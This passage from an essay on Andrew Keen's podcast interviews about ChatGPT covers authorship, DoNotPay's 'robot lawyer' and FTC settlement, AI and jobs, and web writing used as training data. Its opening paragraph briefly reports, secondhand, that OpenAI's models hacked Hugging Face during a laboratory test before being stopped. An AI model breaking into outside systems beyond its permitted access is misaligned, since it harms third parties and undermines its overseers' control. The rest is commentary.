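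Keen had good reason to hesitate, because a system doesn't need to be conscious to do damage. Teare himself gave an example that summer while arguing that companies react faster than regulators. He pointed out that OpenAI had caught and stopped its own models after they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, during a laboratory test. Keen reports this without comment.

By the summer of 2026, Keen had stopped asking whether AI was good for anything and took it for granted that it would destroy jobs on a large scale. He worried about how people without wages would pay for housing, healthcare and food. In episode 2997, from that summer, Teare celebrated the end of the working class and promised that AI would give everyone access to intelligence. Keen, in *Let Them Eat Intelligence*, called this promise another Silicon Valley "freebie". Teare also dismissed the economist Daron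 Acemoglu, who wants governments to steer AI towards helping workers, as an example of the "fetishization of workers". Keen asked Teare three times what the government should do about the job losses, and Teare finally said, "Allow it to happen."

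## Interviews with writers, scientists and technology critics

Unlike Teare, most of Keen's guests appeared only once or twice, usually to promote a book. Their opinions on AI are their own, but the interviews can show which questions about ChatGPT Keen thought worth asking, and when. Interviews about books unrelated to AI are the most informative, because Keen is more likely to have raised the subject himself with a novelist who has written about war than with a computer scientist, who will talk about chatbots anyway. Even so, the novelist may have brought up ChatGPT, or an editor at the literary website Lit Hub may have put it in the title to attract readers.

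Keen interviewed Gary Marcus, the psychologist who later testified beside Altman, once before ChatGPT's release and once after. According to the title of the November 2022 episode, machines will probably never replicate human writing. The second episode, Lit Hub's *Why We're Going to Need More Human Intelligence*, came out on 29 December, and its full title also calls for more liberal arts education in "our imminent age of AI". Both episodes have the same notes, which only introduce Marcus as author of *Rebooting AI*, so this comparison is based on the titles alone.

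The November title is about a limit on machines, while the December title treats their arrival as settled and turns to what people should learn. Marcus could have held both views. In *Rebooting AI* (2019), he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that programs trained on text learn which words go together without forming a reliable picture of the world. If such programs are about to be everywhere, people need enough general education to catch their mistakes. ChatGPT had probably made the subject more urgent without changing Marcus's opinion of the technology.

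### Authorship

Three Keen On titles about chatbots or generative AI appeared within eight days in January 2023, according to Lit Hub. One guest, the publisher Stephen Rubin, acknowledges in Lit Hub's *Why Publishing Mogul Stephen Rubin Remains Cheerful* that a chatbot could have written 85 percent of published books, but he is optimistic about the book business.

Rubin ran Doubleday when it published *The Cult of the Amateur*. Keen's argument in that book relied on professional publishers to pick out what was worth reading, but Rubin was now conceding that most of what they picked was replaceable. He is unlikely to have meant the figure literally, because ChatGPT could not then write a coherent full-length book, so his remark is more a criticism of publishers than praise for chatbots.

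A week later the thriller writer Dean Koontz sided with human authors. The claim that ChatGPT will never replicate their "soul" appears only in the title of Lit Hub's *Dean Koontz on How to Sell 500 Million Books*, and the note mentions "the problem with AI" without explaining it. James Patterson, another bestselling novelist, makes a fuller case in an undated post. He argues that AI "will never produce truly great literature", but adds that most readers wouldn't want its fiction even if it were decent, because they want to connect with a living author. The second argument is safer because it doesn't depend on how well machines write.

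Stephen Marche, a novelist and essayist, had tried the tools himself. On his first visit in 2023, he discussed how generative AI would become "the pocket calculator of language", according to Keen On America. The comparison is reassuring because calculators took over long division without putting mathematicians out of work, but calculators give the right answer, which ChatGPT often didn't. According to the title of his second episode, on 11 May, Marche explains why such technologies will make creators "more valuable than ever".

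By then Stephen Marche had created *Death of an Author*, a novella 95 percent written by AI tools. He discussed it that week on The Creative Penn (2023), a podcast for authors, and began by asking whether he was speaking to a robot. He traced his interest in AI writing to his 2012 essay against the digital humanities, which use computers to study literature, and said he didn't think his critique had changed.

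The novella suggests how a sceptic could also expect creators to gain. Marche used software to generate nearly all the sentences, but he still had to decide what to ask for and what to keep. If fluent prose costs almost nothing, that judgement becomes scarce. Creators as a group may still earn less. A few with reputations could prosper while people who sold serviceable prose lose their income, much as in the winner-take-all economy Keen describes in his later books.

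Writer's Digest's *Do Not Go Gentle* reports that the New York Times disliked the novella and concluded that AI "will never pose a threat to the real thing". It also mentions a science fiction magazine that stopped accepting stories after a flood of machine-written ones. The magazine's problem resembles Keen's fear in 2007 that free rubbish would bury good work, and even bad stories were enough to cause it.

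In June, the novelist Andrew Krivak talked with Keen about war, language and memory. According to Lit Hub's *Andrew Krivak on War, Language, Memory*, he also explained why, in his opinion, programs like ChatGPT will never understand beauty. Keen's essay of two weeks earlier barely addresses the older cultural question, but the interviews show that he was still interested in it, or at least let his guests pursue it.

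### Machine writing after 2023

These guests were right about much of what ChatGPT produced in early 2023, but they usually made claims about what it could never do. In an experiment reported in 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh gave non-expert readers poems by famous poets and imitations by an early version of ChatGPT. The readers could not reliably tell them apart and rated the imitations higher for beauty. Porter and Machery suspected that the readers preferred simpler poems, and a program can produce something beautiful without understanding it, so the experiment does not refute Krivak's claim. Readers gave poems lower ratings when told that a machine had written them, which supports Patterson's second argument.

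When Keen posted Claude's summary of a conversation with Teare in spring 2025, he complained in Keen On America that it sounded like the work of a twelve-year-old. He then posted another AI summary, called it "Smarter for sure", and added, "Maybe Keith is right."

Novelists were making similar concessions. In Creators' *Does ChatGPT Write Me Better Than I Do?*, from November 2025, a novelist and columnist finds what appears to be ChatGPT's imitation of the column "not that bad". In *Will AI Eventually Replace Novelists?*, John Gilstrap (2026) posted a chatbot's answer to the question in his title. Even this defence of human authors, according to which the human voice "remains stubbornly difficult to replicate", was written by a machine. Competent short prose is no longer a good way to distinguish human writers from machines, though neither example shows that a machine can write a great novel.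 The remaining case for human novelists rests on greatness or on what readers want.

### Joshua Browder and DoNotPay

Keen interviewed Joshua Browder, the founder of DoNotPay, which began as a website for appealing parking tickets. The interview came out on 20 December 2022, according to CS-SIS's *Chat GPT Link Roundup*. Keen had worried in 2007 that amateurs would displace experts, and Browder proposed to replace some of them with software. Lit Hub gave the interview a welcoming title, *How ChatGPT Empowers Consumers and Might Mean the End of (Human) Lawyers*, but five months later Keen mocked technology firms for calling their products empowering.

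Browder's argument was narrower than the title. Above the Law (2023), a legal news site, quotes him praising human rights and Supreme Court lawyers. He wanted to replace lawyers "charging hundreds of dollars for copying and pasting documents", so that ordinary people would rarely need a lawyer. He also wrote that no lawyer "will get out of bed to help you with a $400 refund". This is his best point, because without software people disputing small sums usually get no help at all, though bad advice can still cost them more than the refund.

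In January 2023 DoNotPay announced that its "robot lawyer" would fight a client's speeding ticket in court the next month. The software was to listen to the case and generate responses with the help of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. *A.I. chatbot lawyer backs away from first court case defense* (Hearing, 2023) reports that Browder called it off on 25 January because, he said, threats from state bar prosecutors made six months in jail seem likely. ABA Journal reported that the company replaced the slogan "World's First Robot Lawyer" with "Your AI Consumer Champion" that June, and that Browder faced three federal lawsuits during the year.

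The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, announced a complaint against DoNotPay in September 2024. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired attorneys to check the quality of its legal features. In the complaint, which Techdirt quotes, the FTC also objected that DoNotPay had built the service partly on a connection to ChatGPT, and that none of its technology had been trained on a comprehensive and current body of law.

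DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The FTC's commissioners approved the final order 5–0 on 16 January 2025. The company had to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence that it does. The FTC had charged DoNotPay with selling the service as a substitute for a lawyer without checking whether it was one. The case did not settle whether software can do routine legal work.

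The penalty was less than one percent of the company's funding, which CodeX's *DoNotPay*, a page in Stanford's directory of legal technology, listed as $28 million. The page still listed the company as active in August 2026. AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) ranked DoNotPay seventh among AI tools for legal teams. Keen interviewed Browder again, at an unknown date. The Keen On America note still calls DoNotPay "the world's first robot lawyer", and Keen writes that he began by asking Browder what being American meant to him.

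Keen was suspicious of Silicon Valley, but Browder was not the only enthusiast he had on the show. In June 2023, a few weeks after Keen's essay, he interviewed Bob Muglia, a former Microsoft executive, in an episode Lit Hub titled "Why We Should Trust the Promise of AI and Its Creators". David Blake, who runs a company called BookClub, was more guarded in Lit Hub's *David Blake Explains Why He Is Cautiously Optimistic*.

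### Power and work

AI came up later in the interviews about corporate power. Larry Downes, an internet industry analyst, appeared the day before Marcus's second episode. Neither the title of his episode on Lit Hub, *How the Federal Government Failed to Rein in Big Tech in 2022*, nor its note mentions AI. The title predicts "the same inaction" in 2023. This was half right, because Congress passed no major law on the subject that year, but the government sued Google in January and Amazon in September.

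The journalist Brian Merchant appeared on Keen On America twice in 2023, and the show's notes mention generative AI only for the second interview. In January, he and Keen discussed Google, Meta, Apple and Amazon, unrest among technology workers, and regulation. In September, they discussed what the Luddites could teach an age of "gig work and generative AI", according to the notes. Merchant had been working on his history of the Luddites before ChatGPT came out, so he was adding generative AI to a complaint about work that he was already making.

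Merchant says in 99% Invisible's *Blood in the Machine* that most of us mistake the Luddites for "technophobes or people who hate technology". According to New Books Network's *Blood in the Machine*, his book describes English workers who rebelled two centuries ago because factory owners were using machines to "erase and degrade their livelihoods". On this view, the important questions about a machine are who owns it and who loses by it. Keen had asked much the same about Kodak and Instagram, though he looked to legislation for a remedy. The Luddites lost, so their history is better evidence that their grievance was justified than that their tactics worked.

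Erik Larson, a computer scientist who wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared on Keen On America to discuss what the show called Silicon Valley's "failure to change anything since the 1950s". That is plainly false of daily life, but more defensible if Larson meant the basic ideas, since researchers were already building simple neural networks in the 1950s.

In November 2023 the Oxford professor Viktor Mayer-Schönberger called for regulation of "big data companies like OpenAI", according to Keen On America. That phrase puts OpenAI in the same class as Google and Facebook, a grouping Altman had resisted in the Senate. The interview's title, *How to protect our all-too-human superpower of creative thinking*, also reflects Keen's cultural complaint. Mayer-Schönberger had already proposed in *Reinventing Capitalism in the Age of Big Data* (2018) that the largest companies share some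 of their data with smaller rivals. This would address concentration more directly than the licences Altman wanted.

### Web 2.0 as training data

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, drew the most direct link between Keen's old subject and his new one. According to Keen On America, in episode 1641 he discussed the online data, "especially social media content", used to train ChatGPT to mimic human language. John Borthwick, an early investor in social media, had made the same point about three months earlier, in the show's episode on the origins of the social media age.

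A language model learns to predict the next word in a text. After each guess, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word more likely, and training takes hundreds of billions of words. Books alone don't provide enough text, and they contain few everyday exchanges, such as strangers asking each other how to fix a boiler. Blogs, forums and other Web 2.0 sites had been collecting text in the necessary quantity and variety for nearly twenty years, mostly from people who wrote for free.

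In 2020, OpenAI reported that GPT-3's training text included a large sample of the public web, books, Wikipedia, and pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and voted up. Amateurs had therefore helped select the text as well as write it. OpenAI published no comparable list for ChatGPT, and many Facebook posts are visible only to people who log in. The phrase "especially social media" may therefore be too strong if it means only social networks, but it is more plausible if it includes forums and blogs.

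In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the writer Ted Chiang (2023) compared ChatGPT to a faulty photocopier. The copier compressed a floor plan to save space and labelled three rooms of different sizes as 14.13 square metres each. Chiang argued that ChatGPT likewise keeps an approximate version of the web and fills the gaps with plausible text. It paraphrases where Google quotes, and a paraphrase may not lead readers back to the blogger who wrote the original, as a quotation can.

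The use of online writing to train ChatGPT complicates both of Keen's complaints. In 2007 he had dismissed amateur writing, but it helped train the model. He had underrated YouTube in the same way. His later complaint, that internet companies package their users as the product, becomes stronger. People who posted on Reddit at least got to use Reddit, but they had no agreement with OpenAI, whose product might compete with them for paid work. Training a model still differs from surveillance capitalism, because the model mainly needs examples of language, regardless of who wrote them.

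Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would charge companies for large-scale access to its posts. In 2024 it made deals with Google and OpenAI, and the money went to Reddit, not to the people who wrote the posts. Early in 2024, Keen interviewed Ed Newton-Rex, a former Stability AI executive, about the "dire consequences" of AI companies "scraping" data without acknowledging its creators, according to Keen On America. Newton-Rex had founded Fairly Trained, which certifies AI companies that get permission for the work they train on.
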